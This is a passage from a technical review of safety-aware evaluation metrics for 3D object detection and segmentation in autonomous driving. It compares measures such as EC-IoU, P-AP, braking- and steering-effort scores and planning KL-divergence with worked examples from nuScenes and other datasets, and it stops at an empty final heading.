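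The largest effect appears on TUMTraf, a dataset recorded at a junction in Germany with sensors on a vehicle and at the roadside. Liao and colleagues evaluated six versions of one detector on the objects visible from the ego vehicle. They required an overlap of 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for bicycles and 0.3 for pedestrians, measured first by IoU and then by EC-IoU.

| Sensors | mAP with IoU | mAP with EC-IoU |
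|---|---|---|
| Vehicle camera | 28.56 | 30.98 |
| Vehicle lidar | 56.98 | 55.09 |
| Vehicle camera and lidar | 61.92 | 60.94 |
| Vehicle and roadside cameras | 54.11 | 43.33 |
| Vehicle and roadside lidar | 67.49 | 55.76 |
| Vehicle and roadside cameras and lidar | 71.11 | 68.44 |

The roadside lidar raises mAP by 10.5 points with IoU but by only 0.7 points with EC-IoU. The researchers conclude that combining the two viewpoints tends to place boxes slightly too far from the ego vehicle.

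"Slightly" could mean a few centimetres. For the 4 m vehicle at 10 m, an ordinary IoU threshold of 0.7 allows an error of 0.71 m in either direction. With EC-IoU and α = 2, the limits are 0.86 m for a box that is too near and 0.58 m for one that is too far. A small shift could therefore turn many hits into misses if most boxes were already close to the limit. Signed distance errors would show how large the shift is, which mAP cannot.

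### Two other rules for what counts as a hit

*Contour Errors* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the matching rule. For each box in a pair, the method takes the corners nearest to the ego vehicle, three in a view from above or six in three dimensions. It measures how far each corner is from the surface of the other box, and the largest of these distances is the contour error. A pair counts as a match if the error is at most 0.5 m for pedestrians, 2.5 m for cars and 4 m for trucks.

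The contour test is meant to tolerate small rotations, which can greatly reduce IoU, while still taking heading into account, unlike matching by centre distance. On nuScenes, 47% of the car matches and 75% of the pedestrian matches under this test had an IoU below 0.7. Hardly any car or pedestrian pairs passed the IoU test but failed the contour test.

Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that more matches do not make a better safety metric. They chose the limits to maximise a tracking score, which favours generous limits, and capped them at half the diagonal of a typical box. A detection can place a car 2.5 m too far away and still count as correct. The contour error also does not distinguish boxes that are too near from boxes that are too far, since it is 1 m for both boxes in the example. Selecting the nearest corners made little difference. It found 27,307 of about 58,000 cars, compared with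 27,289 with all eight corners. Kaul and colleagues suggest making the limit depend on distance, for example 1 m for objects within 10 m and 4 m beyond 30 m.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) proposes a planning-aware average precision (P-AP) that treats the two directions of error differently. It leaves out hidden objects and rejects any box whose nearest surface is more than 0.5 m further away than the real one, a margin that represents the clearance a planner keeps anyway. A remaining box is a hit if the average distance between its four corners and the true corners is within a limit, which is set in turn to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m. In the example, the far box is never a hit, while the near box is a hit at the 1, 1.5 and 2 m limits.

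Tanaka and colleagues tested this with a planner on nuPlan, a dataset for evaluating planners in simulation. They gave the planner the true objects but moved some by 0.6 m. The driving score combines several criteria, including collisions, and higher is better.

| Objects moved | mAP | P-AP, mean over classes | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| within 20 m, nearer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
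| within 20 m, further away | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| beyond 20 m, nearer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| beyond 20 m, further away | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

The results for objects within 20 m are direct evidence of the asymmetry. Moving them away lowered the driving score by 0.07, while moving them closer raised it slightly, and mAP was the same in both cases. Beyond 20 m, P-AP fell just as far but the driving score hardly changed, so a fixed margin is too strict for distant objects. The test used a shift just above the 0.5 m margin. A shift of 0.4 m would not have triggered the rule, although it would also have brought the vehicle closer to a collision.

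Heading errors mattered at least as much. Rotating the objects by 7.5 degrees lowered the driving score to 0.854, about as low as moving nearby objects away did, and rotating them by 45 degrees lowered it to 0.654. Centre-distance mAP stayed at 100 throughout, while P-AP fell to 91.1 and 49.7 respectively because rotation moves the corners.

A slow detector also causes position errors. If the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s and the detector takes 0.1 seconds, the car is 1.5 m closer by the time the planner receives the box. When the vehicle is approaching an object, this error is always in the dangerous direction unless the system corrects for it. Tanaka and colleagues therefore propose a second score. To compute it, they correct each box using the detector's own speed estimate, then compare it with the object's position when the calculation finishes. The camera-based detector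 BEVFormer had a higher mAP than PointPillars (41.7 against 39.0), but it took 416 milliseconds, while PointPillars took 34. On the new score, BEVFormer scored 18.3 and PointPillars 38.0.

### Errors to the side

A vehicle needs to know how much room it has beside it, as well as how far away objects are along the road. Suppose an ego vehicle 1.9 m wide is approaching a parked car whose nearer side is 1.8 m from the line that the middle of the ego vehicle will follow. It will pass with a gap of 0.85 m. If the predicted box for the parked car is shifted 0.5 m away from the path, the gap appears to be 1.35 m, and the planner might steer closer to the car. If the box is shifted 0.5 m towards the path, the gap appears to be only 0.35 m, and the vehicle may slow down or swerve unnecessarily.

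The metrics barely distinguish these errors, and USC even gives the more dangerous one a higher score, with 0.80 for the box shifted away from the path and 0.76 for the one shifted towards it. Either shift leaves a strip of the car uncovered in the camera view, and the strip happens to be larger when the box shifts towards the path. EC-IoU with α = 2 gives 0.56 and 0.57, because both sides of the parked car are almost equally far from the ego vehicle. P-AP accepts both boxes, since the distance to the nearest surface changes by only 6 cm. SDE measures distance from the ego vehicle's path and gives an error of 0.5 m for both, so only the sign of that error separates them clearly.

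### Can a detector score well by drawing huge boxes?

If a metric mainly penalises overstating the free road, a detector could score well by making every box too large or placing it too near. The vehicle would then brake for obstacles that are further away than they seem, or stop where there is room to pass. The table adds a third box to the original example. This box has the right centre but is 12 m long instead of 4 m, so it reaches from 4 m to 16 m.

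| Metric | 1 m too near | 1 m too far | Three times too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation error | 1 m | 1 m | 0 m |
| IoU | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| SDE | 1 m | 1 m | 4 m |
| USC | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| EC-IoU, α = 2 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Contour error | 1 m | 1 m | 4 m |
| P-AP | hit from the 1 m limit | no hit | no hit |

The objection applies to USC, which gives the 12 m box a perfect score. A planner using that box would calculate 4 m of free road instead of 8 m. At 20 km/h, stopping in 8 m takes gentle braking of 1.9 m/s², while stopping in 4 m takes 3.9 m/s².

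NDS-USC reduces the problem only slightly. Half of it is NDS, and only a tenth of NDS measures size error. If every object in a test were a vehicle seen from directly behind, a detector that tripled the length of each box and made no other error would have an NDS of 0.93 and an NDS-USC of 0.97, so the safety-oriented score would be the more lenient one. A box shifted far towards the ego vehicle is penalised more, because its centre is too far from the object's centre to count as a match. It is therefore counted as both a miss and a false positive.

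Liao and colleagues recognised that rewarding coverage alone during training would not work, because shrinking a box that already covers the object would not increase the reward. They therefore added an ordinary accuracy loss. In one experiment, the coverage term made up a fifth of the total loss.

The other metrics have stronger safeguards. EC-IoU adds the area outside the object to the denominator and reaches 1 only for a perfect box. Contour errors measure distance in both directions, so a protruding corner of the predicted box counts as much as an uncovered corner of the real object. P-AP compares all four corners. SDE penalises a box that protrudes towards the ego vehicle but ignores the far side, so a box from 8 m to 20 m would have an SDE of zero.

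Tanaka and colleagues' results suggest that an error of 0.6 m towards the ego vehicle does no harm in most driving. They did not test errors of several metres, and their driving score combines comfort, progress and safety, so it cannot show how often needless braking would lead to a rear-end collision. To check for errors in both directions, a developer can report how often the nearest surface is placed too far away, how often it is placed too near, and by how much each time.

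### Where wrong pixels lie

In segmentation, errors of shape are patches of wrongly labelled pixels. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) point out in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* that the same number of wrong pixels can be harmless or dangerous. Five scattered pixels matter less than five in a cluster, and a cluster in the vehicle's path matters most. If a camera's 1,080 rows cover a height of 10 m at a distance of 50 m, each pixel covers less than 1 cm of that height.

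Their metric rates the network's output as safe or unsafe in three steps. It first discards errors outside a chosen critical region of the image. It then ignores errors on the border between two objects if the network assigned the class from the other side of the border, because annotators often cannot place borders exactly either. This is acceptable only if the planner keeps enough clearance to cover the difference. Finally, the metric slides a square window across the image and reports "unsafe" if the share of wrong pixels inside it exceeds a limit. For example, 8 wrong pixels in a 5-by-5 window make up 32%, which exceeds a limit of 20%.

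Checking windows of only one size can miss a violation of the error limit. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which no 2 by 2 pixel window has more than one wrong pixel (25%), but a 3 by 3 window has four (44%). With a limit of 40%, only the larger window fails. The program must therefore check larger windows too, but not all of them. If an image contains 10,000 wrong pixels and the limit is 50%, no window of 142 by 142 pixels or larger can exceed the limit.

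The result again depends on the choice of smallest window and limit. A post 5 pixels wide fills only a tenth of a 50-by-50-pixel window, so missing it would not exceed a 20% limit. The window has to be small enough that missing even the thinnest object the vehicle must not hit would exceed the limit.

A graded score, such as the share of each pedestrian's pixels that the network labels correctly within a zone ahead of the vehicle, can show more than a yes-or-no verdict. It should be calculated separately for each person, because someone 10 m away covers about 25 times as many pixels as someone 50 m away and would dominate a combined total. But this score has the same weakness as USC, because a network that labels the whole zone as pedestrian would get 100%.

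Relevance-weighted IoU avoids this by weighting each pixel and counting both missed and wrongly added pixels. Suppose an image contains 900 pedestrian pixels on the pavement, with a weight of 0.1 each, and 100 in the lane, with a weight of 1 each. If the network misses only the 100 in the lane, ordinary IoU is 0.90 but the weighted version is 90/190, or 0.47. If it finds all the pedestrian pixels but also labels 400 pixels of empty lane as pedestrian, ordinary IoU is 0.71 and the weighted version is 190/590, or 0.32.

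## How much braking or steering does an error demand?

Scores for position and shape compare two boxes, so they cannot rate a miss or a phantom, which has only one. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates these errors by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer because of them. The results are speeds and accelerations, which engineers can compare with what a car can do.

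### Why misses and phantoms need different costs

Suppose the time to collision (TTC) with an object is 1.5 seconds. If the object is a false detection, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily, which delays it and may cause a car behind to hit it. If the object is a real car that the detector missed, the vehicle drives on, and the longer the miss lasts, the harder it has to brake. TTC is the same in both cases, although only in the second is the vehicle on course to hit the object.

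Kaul and colleagues also measure the two errors differently. They add up the braking over a phantom's whole lifetime, because it can slow the vehicle for as long as it persists. For a miss, they take only the worst moment, because a crash can result from one moment when the brakes are no longer strong enough.

### The braking demand in one frame

Both costs start from the constant deceleration needed to avoid a collision, which traffic researchers call the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC). Engineers already use DRAC in collision-avoidance systems, as *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes.

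Take an ego vehicle driving at 15 m/s with a stationary phantom 40 m ahead. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it covers 4.5 m before it starts to brake, which leaves 35.5 m. Stopping from 15 m/s at a constant rate a takes 15²/(2a) metres, so the vehicle needs

a = 225 / (2 × 35.5) ≈ 3.2 m/s²

For a closing speed Δv, a distance R and a reaction time t, the general formula is

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t)) = Δv / (2 × (TTC − t))

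The second form shows that, at equal TTC, the braking demand is proportional to the closing speed, so TTC alone doesn't determine it. The phantom and a car 10 m ahead that the ego vehicle is approaching at 3.75 m/s both have a TTC of 2.7 seconds, but the car demands only 0.8 m/s² of braking.

How demanding it is to brake at 3.2 m/s² depends on the road. Westhofen and colleagues describe the brake threat number, which is the required braking divided by the available braking. At 1 or more, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. The number is 0.32 if the vehicle can brake at 10 m/s², but 1.08 on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. Kaul and colleagues use a fixed limit of 10 m/s², so their scores don't change with the road surface.

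### False Speed Reduction for phantoms

False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average braking demand of a phantom multiplied by how long it lasts. If a demand of 3.2 m/s² lasts one second, FSR is 3.2 m/s, or about 11.5 km/h.

In a recording, the demand usually changes from frame to frame. The recorded driver saw no phantom and did not brake, so half a second later the phantom in the example is 32.5 m away and the demand is 4.0 m/s². The demand averages 3.6 m/s² over these two frames, which gives an FSR of 3.6 m/s for the one second they cover.

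FSR is therefore an accumulated demand, and it can far exceed the speed a real vehicle would lose, because a vehicle that had braked in the first frame would be closing more slowly in the second. The worst phantom in the study has an FSR of 200 m/s (720 km/h), equivalent to braking at the 10 m/s² limit for a full 20-second nuScenes scene.

The averaging can raise the FSR further, because the program averages only over frames with a positive demand but multiplies the result by the phantom's whole duration. A phantom that lasts ten seconds and demands 3.2 m/s² during only one of them gets an FSR of 32 m/s instead of 3.2 m/s.

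Because FSR adds up demand over time, it picks up phantoms that look harmless in any single frame. For 19 seconds, one phantom stayed ahead of a car driving at about 8 m/s. Its demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but its FSR reached 7.2 m/s. Adding up demand can also hide sudden braking. In another scene, a phantom that lasted 24 frames at 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted three frames at 6.4 m/s² scored 9.5 m/s. The second is more dangerous for a driver following closely, so each phantom's peak demand is worth reporting next to its FSR.

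### Maximum Deceleration Rate for misses

Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest braking demand in any frame of a miss. Suppose the object 40 m ahead is a real stopped car. If the detector misses it for one second, the demand rises from 3.2 to 5.5 m/s², and after 1.5 seconds it reaches 8.7 m/s². After two seconds it would be 20 m/s². No ordinary car can brake that hard, so the program records the limit of 10 m/s².

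The formula uses the distance to the object's centre instead of its nearest surface, which understates the demand at close range. If the stopped car is 4.5 m long, measuring to its rear end would raise the required deceleration from 8.7 to 10.5 m/s².

MDR also accounts for the missed object's acceleration. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 20 m ahead are both driving at 15 m/s when the car ahead starts to brake at 3 m/s². Their speeds are still equal at that instant, so TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero. MDR is the braking rate at which the ego vehicle would just reach the other car as their speeds become equal, which here is 3.0 m/s².

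This figure is too high, because the published equations don't stop the other car when its speed reaches zero. In those equations, the two cars take 44 seconds to reach the same speed, and the other car is driving backwards for most of that time. If it stops after five seconds, as a real car would, the ego vehicle needs only 2.1 m/s². *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving* (Wang, Popp and Winner, 2022) describes the same flaw in a version of TTC that includes acceleration.

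### Lateral Evasion Acceleration for steering

A vehicle can often steer around an object instead of braking for it. Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA), which Kaul and colleagues adapted from the work of Wang and colleagues, is the smallest sideways acceleration that would avoid the collision:

LEA = 2 × sideways shift / T²

Here T is the time until the predicted collision minus the reaction time. The required shift depends on the widths of the two vehicles. If both are 1.8 m wide and the safety margin is 0.5 m, their centres must be 2.3 m apart.

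The predicted collision time is the first moment when the two vehicles' reachable sets touch. For the stopped car 40 m ahead, this happens after about 1.9 seconds, so T is 1.6 seconds and LEA is 2 × 2.3 / 1.6², or 1.8 m/s². If the stopped car is 1 m to the left of the ego vehicle's path, the ego vehicle needs to shift only 1.3 m to pass it on the right, and LEA falls to 1.0 m/s².

LEA tends to be too high because the reachable sets touch earlier than the vehicles would if they kept their speed. At constant speed, T would be 2.1 seconds and the first figure would be 1.1 m/s² instead of 1.8. In one recorded scene, LEA stayed high even after both vehicles had stopped.

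LEA can also understate the danger of an error, because it doesn't account for whether there is room to steer. In one nuScenes scene, the detector missed a car in the ego vehicle's lane for 38 frames. MDR reached its limit of 10 m/s², while LEA was only about 0.5 m/s². Kaul and colleagues conclude that a gentle lane change would have been enough, but that holds only if the next lane was free.

### One number or two?

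Other researchers combine braking and steering into one value. Wang and colleagues use whichever manoeuvre needs the least acceleration. On recordings of ordinary traffic, they report higher precision and recall than with TTC. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) extends the idea to every direction in which a vehicle could avoid the collision. Westhofen and colleagues describe a different combination, the square root of the sum of the two squared accelerations.

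For the stopped car, which demands 3.2 m/s² of braking or 1.8 m/s² of steering, the minimum is 1.8 m/s² and the square root is 3.6 m/s². The minimum suits a vehicle that detects its surroundings and can choose the easier manoeuvre. It is less suitable for evaluating misses, because a detector that has missed the car ahead may also have missed the one in the next lane. Kaul and colleagues report braking and steering separately, so readers can judge for themselves whether to use the minimum.

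### Three pipelines on two datasets

Kaul and colleagues tested three combinations of detector and tracker. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion uses lidar and cameras. AB3DMOT's detector outputs boxes without velocities, so its tracker estimates velocity from successive positions, while the other two predict it directly. The researchers used data from nuScenes, which is annotated twice a second, and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, which is annotated ten times a second. They counted each missed object or phantom once, however long it lasted. The table shows the results for cars.

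| Dataset | Pipeline | Misses | Phantoms | Total MDR (m/s²) | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 36,239 | 7,550 | 60,242 |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 3,554 | 40,172 | 8,247 | 39,955 |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 3,865 | 3,440 | 9,766 | 4,723 |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 9,074 | 56,614 | 21,214 | 5,315 |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 8,162 | 108,054 | 16,419 | 12,025 |
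| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 8,617 | 7,490 | 19,261 | 1,780 |

On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced about 10% fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but its phantoms had a 51% higher total FSR because they lasted longer or required harder braking. Precision alone would not show this. On Argoverse 2, however, CenterPoint had the higher total FSR.

BEVFusion had the highest precision on both datasets and by far the lowest FSR. But it missed the most cars on nuScenes and had the highest total MDR there. Someone choosing between BEVFusion and AB3DMOT must therefore weigh needless braking against dangerous misses. The FSR and MDR totals have different units, so adding them would require another hand-chosen weight.

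For cars and trucks on both datasets, total MDR ranks the pipelines in the same order as a count of misses, while FSR changes the order in only one of these four comparisons, between AB3DMOT and CenterPoint for cars on nuScenes. The average MDR per missed car on nuScenes was 2.32 m/s² for both AB3DMOT and CenterPoint and 2.53 m/s² for BEVFusion, so most of the difference in total MDR comes from the number of misses. MDR is more useful for deciding which misses to look at first than for ranking pipelines.

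Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical if its MDR is at least 4 m/s², and a phantom critical if its FSR is at least 2.5 m/s. They report that 65% to 93% of errors fall below these thresholds. The share appears to be even higher for some errors on Argoverse 2, where fewer than 1% of the phantom cars from AB3DMOT and CenterPoint were critical. This is partly because annotations at ten frames per second add many momentary phantoms.

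### Do the new scores find anything that TTC misses?

TTC needs a threshold to separate critical objects from harmless ones. In *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) found thresholds from 1 to 4 seconds in the literature. Kaul and colleagues used 2 seconds for their comparison. TTC never fell below 2 seconds for 42% of the 3,237 misses with an MDR above 3 m/s², or for 17% of the 14,471 phantoms with an FSR above 2 m/s.

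They also calculated rank correlations, where 1 or −1 means that two measures rank the errors identically or in exactly opposite order:

| Measure | With TTC | With DRAC |
|---|---|---|
| FSR, phantoms | −0.93 | 0.89 |
| MDR, misses | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| LEA, misses | 0.14 | −0.12 |

FSR mostly duplicates the older measures but also accounts for duration. MDR and LEA rank misses quite differently from TTC and DRAC. Their rankings are not necessarily better, and part of the difference comes from objects that pose no danger. Replacing the reachable sets with a stricter collision test raised the correlation between MDR and DRAC from 0.30 to 0.68.

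Like TTC, MDR misses the danger of following a car closely at equal speed, because the required braking is zero until the car ahead brakes. If both cars are driving at 20 m/s with a gap of 5 m and the car ahead suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle must brake at 8.3 m/s² to avoid hitting it. Westhofen and colleagues describe a variant of the brake threat number that covers this case by assuming that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.

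### Most of the critical misses are off to the side

The braking formula uses only the distance along the ego vehicle's heading, so a car 20 m to the side can get the same score as one straight ahead. Kaul and colleagues rely on a filter to remove such objects. The filter keeps any object whose reachable set could overlap the ego vehicle's within five seconds, and it ignores lanes, barriers and traffic rules. It removes few errors, since 98% of misses and 93% of phantoms pass.

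About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes stayed more than 1.75 m to the side of the ego vehicle's path, and the median distance was over 20 m. Some could still have been dangerous, such as a car approaching a junction from the side, but many were probably oncoming or on another road. Kaul and colleagues argue that comparing the pipelines is still informative because all three went through the same filter. The shared filter makes the comparison consistent, but the totals may mainly reflect how well each pipeline detects cars that don't matter for safety.

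The stricter test predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether the two boxes overlap at any point. Only 2% of misses and 1% of phantoms lead to an overlap. Across all pipelines on nuScenes, the number of misses rated critical or worse falls from 2,946 to 47. This test can be too strict, because it excludes cars that would become dangerous only if they turned or changed lanes. The true number of dangerous misses could be anywhere between 47 and 2,946.

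A map-based filter could narrow the range. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* cites Gelso and Sjöberg, who used road geometry to suppress false alarms at junctions in recordings of real driving. Kaul and colleagues name map-based filtering as a next step and say it would not require changing the three formulas.

### One threshold and one matching rule

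All results come from a single confidence threshold of 0.1, so BEVFusion's few phantoms and many misses may partly reflect how it assigns confidence. A fairer test would compare the pipelines at equal recall or plot the total effort against recall. Kaul and colleagues did not do this because they would have had to match the boxes and rebuild the tracks at every threshold.

The matching rule also affects the scores. If a box's centre is 2.1 m from the object's centre, it falls just outside the 2 m limit, so the object counts as missed and the box counts as a phantom. This can produce a high MDR and a high FSR, even though a planner might handle the misplaced box well. If a phantom disappears and returns with a new track number, the program treats it as two phantoms, each of which may stay below the critical threshold.

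Because of these limits, Kaul and colleagues offer the scores for screening recordings and finding failures worth studying, and explicitly say they are not for safety certification. An engineer would sort missed objects by MDR and phantom detections by FSR, then use LEA and a stricter or map-based filter to discard those too far to the side. The scores need annotated objects, so a vehicle cannot calculate them while driving.

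## How does an error change the vehicle's plan?

Scores for braking and steering effort can rate a missed car as critical even when it is 20 m to the side, on another road. A planner that accounts for the road layout may ignore such a car. Planner-centric metrics therefore run a planner on the detections and measure how its output changes. The best known is planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Ceccarelli and Montecchi used to test their criticality weights.

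### Planning KL-divergence, step by step

Philion and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive over the next four seconds. Its input is a top-down view showing pedestrian crossings, pavements, car parks and the bounding boxes of all objects over the past two seconds. The network divides the area around the car into 30 cm squares and predicts, at quarter-second intervals, the probability that the car will be in each square. They trained it on 1.2 million trajectories of annotated cars in nuScenes.

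To score a detector, the program runs this planner twice on the same moment of a recording, once with the annotated objects and once with the detections. It then compares the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of an outcome given the true objects, and q is its probability given the detections. PKL adds up the divergences for the 16 moments, so a perfect detector scores 0 and higher values are worse.

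Suppose there are only two outcomes, driving on and stopping. With the true objects, the planner gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A phantom beside the road changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, for a divergence of 0.04. A phantom in the lane changes them to 0.2 and 0.8:

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) = 1.35 − 0.21 ≈ 1.15

PKL uses the same formula for misses, phantoms and errors of position or heading, and nobody has to choose weights for them. The planner assumes that other road users don't react to the ego vehicle during the four seconds, so PKL is an open-loop score.

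KL divergence needs a planner that outputs probabilities, but many planners output a single trajectory. If two such trajectories differ at all, the divergence is infinite. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL-based losses because they assume some randomness in the controller or the data. The distance between the two plans can be used instead. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) shows that if a deterministic planner's output is blurred with a bell curve, the squared distance between the plans sets an upper bound on PKL.

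### Tests against noise and human judgement

Philion and colleagues added artificial errors to the nuScenes annotations by shifting, rotating or resizing boxes, deleting objects and adding phantom ones. Both PKL and NDS got worse with each type of error, but PKL was more sensitive than NDS to heading errors.

The two scores differed more when the researchers removed five vehicles from each scene and varied which five. NDS stayed about the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow. PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were near or fast, although nobody had programmed distance or speed into it.

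For the human study, the researchers gave the same scene two different sets of random errors, choosing pairs that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite orders of severity. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched two-second animations and picked the set they considered more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, they picked the set that PKL ranked as worse 79% of the time.

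This is a limited test. The errors were mostly small, apart from a 5% chance of missing each object and exactly one phantom per frame. Many of the choices may therefore have depended on where the phantom was, which NDS ignores by design. NDS is also meant for whole datasets, so the researchers had to approximate it for short clips. Some workers' comments suggest that they thought the car had crashed. The study is evidence that PKL matches human intuition about danger, but it includes no collisions to confirm that intuition.

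### PKL across the nuScenes entries

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) computed PKL for all entries to the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 overall but only 0.47 among detectors with an mAP above 0.45. Ranking by PKL instead of mAP would therefore reorder the leading detectors considerably.

The table shows median PKL, where lower is better, and mAP for two of the detectors. Megvii uses lidar and MonoDIS uses a camera.

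| Scenes | Megvii PKL | Megvii mAP | MonoDIS PKL | MonoDIS mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 | 0.53 | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| Rain | 1.12 | 0.42 | 2.52 | 0.28 |
| Night | 0.30 | 0.37 | 1.22 | 0.08 |
| Ego vehicle stationary | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| At most 10 objects | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 61 to 70 objects | 1.53 | 0.54 | 2.85 | 0.32 |

MonoDIS had an mAP of only 0.08 at night, yet its PKL was better at night than across all scenes. Guo and colleagues suggest that emptier roads make planning easier at night. PKL thus depends on how hard a scene is to drive as well as on the detector. Researchers can use it to compare two detectors on the same scenes, but a good score at night doesn't show that a detector works well in the dark.

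PKL can also be more informative when driving is difficult. At junctions, where a small error is more likely to change the plan, median PKL was 0.06 to 0.18 worse for the three detectors studied in detail, while mAP hardly changed.

PKL also requires a fixed confidence threshold, so it scores a detector at an actual operating point. Guo and colleagues used the threshold with the highest F1 for each class. For cars, that threshold was close to the one with the best PKL. Removing the threshold for cars raised the median PKL of Noah, the best of the three detectors, from 0.65 to 2.02.

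Guo and colleagues reported medians to limit the effect of outliers, but the most dangerous errors are probably among those outliers. Nearly half of the frames could get much worse without changing the median. The mean responds to extreme frames, and a list of the worst frames would show where they are.

### Weighting errors by planning cost

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) criticizes PKL for relying on a particular neural planner, which makes it hard to tell whether the detector or the planner is responsible for a worse score. The paper replaces the planner with a cost function, which rates how undesirable a situation is without specifying how to find the best path.

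Their cost function for nuScenes adds six terms: distance from the lane's centre, deviation from its direction, distance from the goal, control effort, and closeness to other road users now and over the next three seconds. A program learns the weights from 128 scenes of human driving by looking for values that give the drivers' choices a lower cost than similar choices. Paths that minimise the resulting function stay close to the human ones, with an average maximum error of 0.6 to 0.7 m in each direction.

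The gradient of this cost shows how quickly it changes when another road user's position changes slightly. Ivanovic and Pavone use it to weight existing error measures:

weighted error = average over road users of (weight × error)

In one simulated example, another vehicle approaches head-on. Two predictions of its path are equally far from the true path, but one veers into the ego vehicle's path and the other steers away. The gradient is 0.90 for the first prediction, 0.21 for the second and 0.57 for the true path. Each prediction's weight is 1 plus any amount by which its gradient exceeds the true path's, so the first has a weight of 1.33 and the second has a weight of 1. The first error therefore counts a third more than the second, although the paper gives the increase as 25%.

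Another suggested weight is 1 plus the road user's share of the total gradient, so even a car that accounts for the whole gradient counts only twice as much as one that accounts for none of it.

For detection, Ivanovic and Pavone instead tighten the matching distance, dividing it by 1 plus the gradient. With a gradient of 1, a detector must place an object within 1 m rather than 2 m. This rule lowered the Megvii detector's AP for cars, so some of its position errors affected objects that matter for planning. But the rule doesn't give more weight to objects the detector misses entirely, because a miss counts the same at any matching distance.

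A gradient also describes only small changes. Li and Yang (2023) show in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* how this can reverse the ranking of two errors. Suppose the cost of being near an object is 1 divided by its distance in metres. If a detector places an object at 0.9 m instead of 1 m, the gradient method gives an error of 0.100, while the cost changes by 0.111. If it places an object at 2.5 m instead of 2 m, the gradient method gives 0.125, while the cost changes by 0.100. The gradient method therefore rates the second error as worse, although the first changes the cost more.

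### When a changed plan is no worse

Li and Yang also object to measuring only how much the plan changes. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, an error that makes it switch sides changes the plan a lot but does no harm. A small sideways shift that makes the vehicle hit a traffic cone changes the plan much less but is far worse.

An error can also be serious even if it leaves the plan unchanged. If a detector reports phantom objects close to both sides of the vehicle, the planner may keep the vehicle going straight because it has no better option. But the planner now calculates that there is no safety margin, and a slightly larger error might make it brake or swerve.

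The planner assigns a utility to each possible action and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. The TIP metric, named after its paper's title, measures how much a perception error reduces the correct action's advantage over each alternative. The score is the largest of these reductions.

In one of their examples, a vehicle 2 m wide drives along the middle of a 6 m wide road with a cone ahead. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is within 1 m of the centre line and 0 otherwise. Braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is. The cone is actually 2 to 3 m left of the centre line, but the detector places it 0 to 1 m left.

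Driving on scores 5 points higher than braking given the true position, but 5 points lower given the detected position, so the vehicle brakes needlessly. The advantage of driving on, the correct action, has fallen by 10 points, and the TIP score is −10.

Li and Yang divide such an error into two parts. The planning-critical part changes the comparison between the two actions, and the planning-invariant part doesn't. To separate them, they treat both the error and the difference in utility as functions of the cone's position:

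- The error e is +1 where the detector wrongly places the cone, −1 where the cone really is, and 0 elsewhere.
- The difference in utility u between driving on and braking is −5 in the middle 2 m of the road and +5 elsewhere.

The planning-critical part is the component of e that has the same shape as u. Its share of the squared error is

(integral of e × u)² / (integral of e² × integral of u²) = (−10)² / (2 × 150) = 1/3

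The other two thirds are planning-invariant. If the detector had instead placed the cone 2 to 3 m to the right, it would have been wrong by 5 m. But the whole error would have been planning-invariant, with a first integral of zero, because the vehicle can drive on in either case.

An error can make the right action look better. If the cone could be anywhere within 1.5 m of the centre line, braking is better than driving on by 1.7. If the detector narrows this to within 0.5 m, the advantage grows to 5. TIP does not penalise this error, but PKL penalises any change in the planner's probabilities.

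### How TIP and PKL differ in practice

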